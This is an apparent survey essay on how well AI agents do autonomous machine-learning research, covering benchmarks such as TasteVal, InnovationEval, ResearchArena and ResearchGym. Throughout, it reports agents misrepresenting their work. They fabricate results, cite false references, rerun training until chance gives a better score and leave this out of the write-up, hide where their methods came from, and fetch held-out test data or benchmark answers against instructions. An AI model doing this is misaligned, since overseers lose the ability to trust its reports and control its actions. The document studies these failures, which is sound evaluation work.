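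Part of the answer is probably that the two teams looked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented evidence to make a conclusion more compelling. They would not have counted an honest mistake, such as writing "ten random starts" when the program had run nine. Lee and colleagues would have counted it, and they used a model grader to check every paper against each criterion. Some of the 114 would presumably not count under Kirgis and colleagues' definition, though *Beyond fabrication* did not try to judge intent.

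The scaffold may also have helped. In the shadow runs, the main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents. It caught all five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, so none reached the final paper, and a check of final papers alone would have missed them.

The tasks also constrained the agents differently. The shadow agents could narrow the question until their evidence was enough to answer it, and they repeatedly did. Lee and colleagues' agents had to meet a long list of fixed conditions, and an agent that misses one can admit it, do more work, or write as though it had met the condition. Applying the stricter check to the one shadow paper with public files would help separate these explanations.

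Other studies suggest that the shadow runs are the exception. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, an earlier test whose developers found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks. Owen also reported misleading write-ups from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of innovation.

### What an acceptance is worth

Agents have had more success with peer review, in which a conference sends each paper to a few researchers who don't know who wrote it. Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, generates ideas, explores a branching tree of experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues report that one scored above the acceptance threshold and that the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops run alongside the main conference and usually have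 lower standards for acceptance, since they exist partly to discuss early work.

The startup Intology reported a stronger result for its system, Zochi. ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. The paper presents an automated method that uses conversation to get language models to break their safety rules. People played a larger part in this work, though accounts of how large differ, even within the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The study limits the human role to preparing the manuscript in one place, but adds internal review and the reply to reviewers in another. It reports how many papers were submitted for AI Scientist-v2 but not for Zochi.

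The number of attempts matters because producing papers is cheap. Scientific American reported that the AI Scientist wrote a formally passable machine-learning paper in 15 hours for about $140, an estimate by Jeff Clune, one of its developers. The $3,000 that each shadow agent had for model use would pay for 21 such papers. If each paper had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about two in three. A developer could then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejected papers. One acceptance in three disclosed attempts is therefore better evidence than one in an unknown number, although three attempts are too few to estimate a rate.

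Peer review is also unreliable when people write all the papers. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent a set of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, about half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted, which is half of its list. Roughly half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

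Conference reviewers have limited time and often little expertise in the exact topic, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to verify every line. Acceptance shows that a paper can pass for competent work among the people who normally judge it, but not that the experiments happened as described, because reviewers don't usually audit the logs. Passing review is still an achievement for a workshop-level paper, although Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, an outside researcher quoted by Scientific American, saw no real novelty in the AI Scientist's approach.

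### Reviewers who can open the files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of papers alone with reviews that also drew on the code and logs. In their test, ResearchArena, they gave three agents 13 fields of computer science to work in, such as computer vision and operating systems. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Each agent made three attempts per field, for a total of 117 papers.

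An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave those by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR. But this reviewer was bad at telling good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the AI reviewer put them only 0.25 points apart. It would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

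The three agents then reviewed every paper, with access to the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues inspected all 117 papers and their files themselves.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
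| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The drop in scores can't be attributed to the files alone, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. The inspection is better evidence of what the files added, because a reader of the paper alone can't tell that a number differs from the one in the log, or that the agent never ran a baseline it reports. The row for false references includes real works cited with wrong details as well as invented ones.

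Codex had a clean record, but it planned about half as many experiments as Claude Code and often presented its papers as pilot studies. This made its results easier to report accurately and limited what they could establish. A paper can pass an integrity check by truthfully reporting an experiment too weak to show whether the idea works. Codex's average score did not rise when Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in the eight fields that need graphics processors on much faster hardware.

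Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference. The agents that wrote them date from early 2026, and the *Into the Unknown* results suggest that the best newer agents report their work more accurately. Zhang and colleagues also did the inspection themselves. They concentrated on integrity because two people can settle whether a number matches a file more easily than whether an idea is new.

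### When graders know that an AI wrote the paper

A specialist who knows that a machine wrote a paper may read it less charitably, or may excuse faults they wouldn't accept from a colleague. The shadow evaluations can't show which happened, because nobody graded a human paper under the same conditions. The scientists who reviewed papers for Lee and colleagues knew that all of them came from AI, but not which agent had written each one. Hiding the agents' identities protects the ranking of the agents from this bias, but not the overall verdict on the papers.

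For some purposes, it does no harm for reviewers to know whether an agent or a human did the work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a researcher who hands a project to an agent will also know who did the work, and will judge it by whether it advances the project. The person who asked for a prototype is the right judge of whether it is useful to them. But comparing agents with human researchers would require specialists who read human and AI papers on the same question without being told which is which, and who had not written any of them.

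Model graders may favour work by the same model. GPT-6 Astra was both the grader in *Into the Unknown* and the agent with the best results. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Like the original grader, Opus 5.5 found the fewest integrity faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably isn't just favouritism. But Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while the original grader passed six. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, though with so few papers this could be chance. The two graders agreed on 22 of the 30 papers, about the same rate as the two NeurIPS committees.

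## Experiments that separate having an idea from carrying it out

When specialists reject an agent's paper, as they did with both papers in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the verdict doesn't show which stage of the work failed. Suppose an agent returns a bird classifier no more accurate than the one it started with. The final score would be the same whether the agent had a poor idea, thought of capping the loss but left out the warm-up so that training stalled, or built a capped version that worked but dropped it after one unlucky test.

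Let $q$ be the chance that the agent picks an idea good enough to succeed, and $e$ the chance that it carries out such an idea properly. The project succeeds with probability $qe$. A success rate of 10% could mean that the agent rarely picks a good idea ($q = 0.1$, $e = 1$), that it botches most of its good ideas ($q = 1$, $e = 0.1$), or something in between, such as $q = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$. Running the agent more times would give a more precise estimate of the success rate but would not separate the two causes.

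An experimenter can separate the two by holding one fixed. If the agent gets an idea already known to work, $q$ is 1 and the success rate measures only $e$. Kim and colleagues did roughly this when they supplied a paper and deleted parts of its code. If the same person or program carries out ideas from different sources, $e$ stays about the same, so differences in the results come from the ideas.

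### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval began as an end-to-end test and later also tested execution, because newer models had probably read the paper containing the answer. The agent had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Owen compared its result with a recent paper's result for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight graphics processors for about 16 days. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again until they succeeded or gave up.

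Neither came close to SDPO. Sol made a small improvement, which on a generous assessment was 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But Sol's method also made training much slower, and the 35% is not adjusted for the extra time.

For example, suppose the baseline scores 40 and SDPO scores 60. A method that ends at 47 gains 7 of the 20 points between them, or 35%. If each of its training steps takes twice as long as SDPO's, the method will be only half finished when the SDPO run ends. By then it might have reached 43, a gain of 3 points, or 15%. These scores are invented, but Owen did arrive at 15% by comparing the methods at similar training times and counting only the gains within the scope of the task. This figure is fairer because anyone using SDPO could also train for longer. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to.

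Fable 5's technique produced no improvement, although its write-up implied otherwise. Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning shows that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen leaves open whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent.

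Both write-ups also overstated how new the work was. They gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had started from those methods. This is harder to catch than a made-up number, because a reader could trace every reported score to a log and still believe that the agent had discovered something useful.

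### Models that already knew the answer

While Owen was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models could still be used to test how far an agent gets when it doesn't need to innovate, but not whether it can innovate.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model tested. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO and searched the starting code for "SDPO" as it worked, but its submission didn't say where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though this contributed little to its score. In a separate run, Owen gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the published result.

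Owen concludes that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. The runs support this, but they don't measure $e$ cleanly. The task called for a novel technique, which encouraged a model that could recall SDPO to alter it instead of copying it carefully. Instructing the model to reproduce SDPO as exactly as possible would test execution better. The comparison also uses only one paper, and some methods are much harder to get working than others.

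"Execution" also covers several abilities. Fable 5.1 may have made a mistake in the code, chosen bad settings, or given up too early on a correct version. As in a replication, an agent that trusts the method should take a bad result as a sign of a bug. Fable 5.1 had reason to trust SDPO if it had memorised the paper, but it still took the negative results as a reason to move on. That is at least partly a failure of judgement, even though the agent was carrying out someone else's idea.

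### TasteVal and its fixed coder

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, instead held the coding fixed to measure "research taste". They define this as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test supplies the problem and measures the other two abilities.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher can follow the measurements live and cancel an experiment, but it never sees the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether it is working for a human or a model. Before the Coder receives each description, another model checks that the Researcher has made the research decisions and left only the implementation to the Coder.

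Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks and have kept them private to avoid contamination. They published one task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good-quality text as well as possible in all nine. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share, without filtering, as a baseline for later selections. The Researcher then has to decide what to try, such as removing spam or repeating the scarce Zulu text more often.

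Each run can last 120 hours in total, with up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful graphics processor. Only the hours when the processor is busy count towards the 40, so a Researcher can think for a long time between experiments without using up its computing budget.

The 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This baseline is demanding because it compares the best expert attempt with a model's average over six runs per task.

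### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing it saves. Someone who chooses better experiments wastes fewer hours on useless ones and reaches a given score sooner. The compute multiplier is

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)},$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach score $s$. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so $s$ is the final score of whichever run did worse.

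If the expert needs the full 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 17.4, the multiplier is $40/17.4 = 2.3$. When the model does worse than the expert, the multiplier is the time the expert needed to match the model's final score, divided by the model's 40 GPU-hours. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so in a typical comparison the expert matched its final score in only about 2.8 GPU-hours. The overall figure is a geometric mean over runs and tasks. For models far from human level, Jaffe and Sherburn made the comparison in steps, using other models as intermediate references.

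Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the expert baseline, but by an uncertain amount. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results on individual tasks often differed by more than a factor of ten. Opus 5.5 refused one task, and leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result (2.25). Claude Fable 5.1 also refused one task and scored 1.68, with an interval that includes values below 1. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including pay.

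From 2023 to December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model, because an unusually easy or hard task tends to shift all the models' figures together.

They also compared final scores regardless of computing time and found much slower improvement. The models' score, normalised to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert makes most of the gains in the first 15 hours of a 40-hour attempt and spends the rest on small refinements. A slight improvement in a model may then let it pass the expert's final score at hour 15 instead of hour 40, so a small difference in the result produces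 a large saving in time. The three-month doubling therefore mainly describes how quickly models reach an expert's level, rather than how far they go beyond it.

### What the expert baseline didn't require

In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) took TasteVal as a sign that AI systems are developing more of the creative intuition people associate with good scientists. An analysis of the models' submissions gives some reason to doubt this. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access compare 540 of the submissions with the literature and sort them into four classes. The examples below apply those classes to the bird classifier.

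| Class | Meaning | In the bird example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | Try five published settings for the cap |
| Composed | Combines published parts largely unchanged | Cap the loss and clean the labels with a known method |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published part | Replace the fixed cap with one that adapts to each species |
| Invented | Contains a part absent from the literature | A loss function built on a new principle |

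None of the submissions counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were Composed. The experts' submissions were 72% Composed, 20% Tuned and 8% Modified, so none were Invented either. A model assigned the labels and may have got borderline cases wrong, but the pattern is clear enough. To beat the experts on TasteVal, a model had to choose and combine known techniques well, but did not need to invent a new one.

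The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. The humans usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one because the idea was failing.

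More thinking time may help with some of this. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the confidence interval includes no improvement.

The clean score also helped the models. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the Researcher had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score. Still, a loss of about half is plausible. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on examples set aside from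 its training data, and its results on these often predicted the real score poorly.

### People carrying out ideas from an AI

A third way to separate the stages is to have people do all the experimental work and vary only where the idea came from. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In their earlier study, experts had rated research ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by experts. The 2025 study tested whether the ideas would hold up when people carried them out.

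They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea in their own area of language technology. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew which ideas came from the agent. Each researcher had three months to carry out the idea and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they submitted code and a four-page paper. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects on the same ten-point scales that an earlier panel had used for the ideas alone.

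| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before they were carried out, but lower on every measure afterward. The study's most secure finding is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. The evidence that the human ideas were better after being carried out is weaker. When Si and colleagues used one average score per project, none of the final differences was statistically significant. Most became significant when they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

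Poor execution doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers rated both groups almost identically on code quality and on how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea. Researchers working on AI ideas did spend fewer hours on average (94 compared with 113), but they were slightly more familiar with their topics.

The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. When they had only the idea, they often assumed the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. With a finished paper, they could see that an elaborate prompting technique hardly beat a simple one, or that the experiments left out an obvious comparison. Six of the AI's ideas involved hiring people to judge a model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Dropping those six projects from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

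These results are now mainly useful as a warning about judging ideas before they are tested, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models and all the ideas were prompting techniques, chosen so that one person could test each one. The experts' ratings before execution correlated only weakly with the ratings afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was negative. The warning still applies because newer models will not make an untested idea easier for a reviewer to judge.

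### Newer tests of questions and designs

Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIDEABENCH*, had 33 models propose hypotheses in 40 narrow fields of science and medicine, once from a fixed reading list and once after searching the literature themselves. Three models graded the proposals by comparing them with earlier papers on the same subject. Searching made the stronger models' ideas more feasible, clearer and more specific, but didn't significantly change their originality. If that is right, better access to the literature helps an agent propose an idea it can actually carry out, but not a more original one. Nobody tried the ideas, though, so the caution from Si and colleagues applies here.

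Having an idea itself involves separate tasks, including choosing a question and designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of question, so a model could beat experts on it and still pick poor projects.

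Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study in which about 900 agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. The weak point was the work's novelty, which is roughly the reverse of what Owen's runs with SDPO suggest.

### Reconciling InnovationEval and TasteVal

The main experiments differ in who had the idea and who carried it out.

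| | Source of the idea | Who carried it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | The agent | The same agent | At most 15% of the published gain |
| InnovationEval with SDPO known or supplied | The paper | The agent | Still below the published result |
| TasteVal | The model under test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best model reached expert scores with less than half the computing |
| Si and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human expert | Human researchers | AI ideas lost their initial lead |

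A direct check in TasteVal doesn't support the idea that models design experiments very well but carry them out badly, and so do well with a separate coder and fail alone. That explanation would have reconciled the TasteVal and InnovationEval results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 4.8 as a single agent that designed its own experiments and wrote its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it acted only as the Researcher. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect is possible. The Coder was the same model, so the check can't show what a better programmer would have added, but it does make it unlikely that the division of labour by itself produced the good results.

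The choice of models explains some of the gap. The agents that had to innovate without knowing SDPO were older than Opus 5.5, and TasteVal scores have recently risen fast enough for a few months to make a real difference. But Fable 5.1, which was tested on both benchmarks, was around the experts' level on TasteVal and still couldn't match SDPO on InnovationEval, even though it had probably memorised the paper.

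The tasks therefore probably account for most of the difference. TasteVal starts from a deliberately weak solution, and both people and models got good scores by combining known techniques. InnovationEval starts from a strong solution, and its target is a method that was good enough to become a paper. The human comparisons also differ. TasteVal's experts each worked on an assigned problem with 40 hours of computing, and many such attempts produce nothing publishable, whereas Owen compared the agents with research that had already succeeded. Without results from people attempting InnovationEval on the same budget, it is hard to say whether 15% is poor or ordinary.

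Noise probably matters as well. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks so that scoring is quick and reliable, so a Researcher who never repeats an experiment loses little. In InnovationEval, chance differences between training runs were large enough to make a useless method look good. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated runs on TasteVal, while the InnovationEval agents repeated them to get a lucky result. In both cases, the models failed to use repetition to find out how much of a difference was due to chance. An agent with this weakness could abandon a correct implementation after a few bad runs or keep a worthless one after a good run, and neither mistake is purely a failure of ideas or of coding.

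A better experiment would have both human experts and agents carry out the same set of ideas, some from papers and some from current models. If the agents did worse than the experts, the problem would be execution, whereas poor results from both groups on the models' ideas would mean the ideas were the problem. Si and colleagues ran the human half of this experiment and suggested using agents for the execution once they were reliable enough. The human half would still cost far more than the agent half, judging by TasteVal, where each expert attempt cost about $9,000.

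## What agent logs show about debugging and judgement

Reading a run's log is an easier way to find out which stage failed. The log records every command the agent issued, the output it got and usually its stated reasons. But it doesn't mark mistakes, so the findings depend on who reads it and how.

### How researchers read a log

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The agents used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers marked three steps: the decisive error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full log.

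In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. Anyone who recorded only that message would have blamed the saving step and missed the real cause. In the median failed run, which had 27 steps, the decisive error came at step 7, the run could no longer be rescued after about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16.

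This tracing is harder than it looks in hindsight. Of the successful runs, 71% also contained at least one error, so someone who reads only failed runs may blame a mistake that didn't cause the failure. Zhao and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each run without the outcome and asked whether the run was already lost. It identified 18% of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements.

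People who read agent logs with a list of failure types also tend to find the failures on that list. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes one scheme with 14 failure modes, while *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* has 45. The same event could count as impatience, overconfidence or poor judgement. Researchers can reduce this bias by having two people label each run separately, reading successful runs too, and comparing agents with people doing the same task. Most of the studies below did not do all of this, so they are better evidence that a fault occurs than of how often it occurs.

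### Faults that announce themselves

Agents routinely repair visible faults. When Zhao and colleagues' agents recovered from an error, they took a median of five steps. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. The table shows what the agents mostly did in failed runs after the point of no return.

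| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Ran checks that could no longer help | 28% | 15% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% |

Agents waste the most effort on repairs based on a wrong diagnosis, because each repair would be reasonable if the diagnosis were right. One agent had to create a shared folder and saw a message that *sudo*, the program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission and, without checking, created the folder somewhere else. Untested assumptions like this caused 31% of the decisive errors. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a folder for a file while running a physics simulation.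 The agent blamed the heating rate and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors.

The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study were weak by current standards, passing only 19% to 45% of their tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. Later agents seem better at recovering from errors. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations never got stuck in a loop of errors. In a comparison with human competitors described below, an agent using the small model GPT-5.4 mini recovered from setbacks more often than the best people did. Measuring how much rarer the loops have become would require repeating the Terminal-Bench study on current models.

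### Why a silent error gives no signal

Suppose the bird agent looks online for more training photographs and downloads a collection that happens to contain 400 of the 1,000 test photographs. With the ordinary loss, the classifier gets 77% of unseen photographs right and 99% of the 400 it has already seen. Its test accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.77 = 0.858.$$

The program runs, the training loss falls, and accuracy rises by almost nine points. An agent normally treats these results as signs that a change worked, so it keeps the new photographs.

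The leak can also hide whether the idea works. Suppose the capped loss is really better, and a classifier trained with it gets 79% of unseen photographs right. The capped loss stops adjusting the classifier for photographs it gets badly wrong, so the classifier memorises a little less and scores 96% on the leaked ones. Its test accuracy is then $0.4 \times 0.96 + 0.6 \times 0.79 = 0.858$, the same as without the cap, so the agent would conclude that the cap does nothing.

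In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a research system was building a model to predict how mutations change a protein's function when it downloaded the test data, despite instructions to avoid it. Nothing crashed, but a separate audit agent that can search the saved record of every step later traced some stored predictions back to the download. The researchers restored an earlier version of the project, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. They also had to exclude a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's answers.

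The newest models still make the mistake of using held-out data during development. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 23 of the 135 papers did this, including two by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6 Astra. People do it too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leaks across 30 fields. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) points out that often the only clue is a result that looks too good. To catch the leak, an agent would have to doubt the kind of result it was trying to get.

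### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as proposing ideas, planning experiments and evaluating the output. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code and drafted the papers. The system produced each idea by combining two published papers, and people helped choose the four to pursue.

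| Idea | Outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents that learn an unfamiliar partner's signals | Failed during coding | Kept returning to an outdated library and wrote a simplified program |
| A planner for unpredictable environments | Failed at evaluation | Replaced the planner with a simpler method |
| A model of an environment trained on what a vision model perceives instead of on pixels | Failed at evaluation | The comparison method was broken |
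| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) from inconsistent answers | Accepted | The detector failed, and the paper explained why |

Agents4Science 2025 accepted the fourth paper. The venue required AI systems as first authors and took 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one person assessed the paper, and two of the AI reviewers and the human reviewer gave it a borderline accept. The system had human help with the paper. People noticed that some of the results were degenerate, which the system had not flagged, and toned down the paper's claims.

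The accepted project did change direction. It began with the idea that a jailbreak prompt makes a model's answers vary in meaning, so high variation should reveal the attack. When this failed, an agent turned the project into a study of the failure. The detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, largely because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector treated low variation as a sign of safety. The accepted paper claimed only that one version of one method failed on two benchmarks, which experiments can show. By contrast, the TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations had argued that no method could work.

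Trehan and Chopra found six recurring failure modes. The agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data, drifted from the planned method, lost track of earlier decisions, declared success despite obvious failure, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and designed weak experiments. Some of these failures combined in the third project. While rewriting a standard method for comparison, Claude Code passed in zeros instead of the real rewards, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The rewritten method performed 95% below its published level, yet one report described the new idea as matching it and the hypothesis as validated.

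Trehan and Chopra trace such claims to agents that read summary reports instead of the raw logs. *Agon* (2026) describes the same fault in another research system, where an agent mistook a five-episode trial run for a finished result. Trehan and Chopra tested four ideas with one or two runs each, too few to show how common any of these failures is, and they used models from 2025.

### Implementation drift

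In implementation drift, the agent replaces the proposed idea with a more familiar one while trying to get the code working. The planner in the second project was supposed to search a tree of possible futures while a model of the environment learned alongside it. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the cloud service kept cutting it off. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error to repair and rewrote the training program, replacing the tree search with a standard actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another rates them.

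Each step of such a slide can look like ordinary debugging. When training with the capped loss stalls, the bird agent might raise the cap from 2 to 5, then to 20. Training works again, but a penalty of 20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, so the cap almost never applies and the loss is effectively the ordinary one. Tests that check whether the program runs will all pass. An agent that deliberately drops the cap and says so has backtracked, which is often the right decision. An agent that drifts loses the cap without deciding to, and its write-up may still call the loss capped.

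Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent caught the change by comparing the finished code with the hypothesis. It also found that the test was useless because the environment was so easy that both the new method and the comparison method got a perfect score.

Newer models at least report such changes better. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between paper and code in all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8, five by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't show that the newer agents make fewer of these changes, since a paper can truthfully describe a simplified method. In 21 of the 64 agent logs that Lee and colleagues read, the agent had replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

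### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that major conferences singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. The agent got the data, the scoring program and the older methods, and had to invent a better method. This produced five tasks with 39 sub-tasks, such as applying the method to another dataset. The main agent used GPT-5 and made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours, $10 of model use and one graphics processor per attempt.

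The agent beat the strongest older method on a task's main sub-task in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average. In that one run, on explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the published method overall, scoring 0.589 to the published method's 0.463 on one measure and 0.525 to its 0.602 on the other.

ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the published method's score, which can make a failure look close to a success. On one task, where a classifier has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the older method and 88.0% for the published one. The ratio is 0.91, even though the agent did worse than the older method. On a scale where the older method scores 0 and the published method scores 1, the agent would score about −5.

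In the logs, agents misjudged whether their jobs were still running. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, started a training job that crashed, and the job's log stopped growing at 12:57. Over more than eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times and noted that the timestamp was stuck, but it decided that the output was probably delayed and kept waiting. In another run, the GPT-5 agent launched three jobs in parallel, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. It scored zero on that task.

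The agents' methods also varied less than their names suggest. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at learning new categories, and every one combined the same kind of small add-on network with a penalty for changing important weights. The agents tended to commit early to a method close to the code they had been given and then adjust it.

### InnovatorBench

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets 20 tasks in language-model research, based on 14 papers. As in ResearchGym, the agent gets working code without the paper's main contribution. A score near 0 means the agent did no better than the baseline, and the reference solution scores about 80. The agent can submit up to four times and sees its score each time. In some tasks, it can use several machines with eight graphics processors each.

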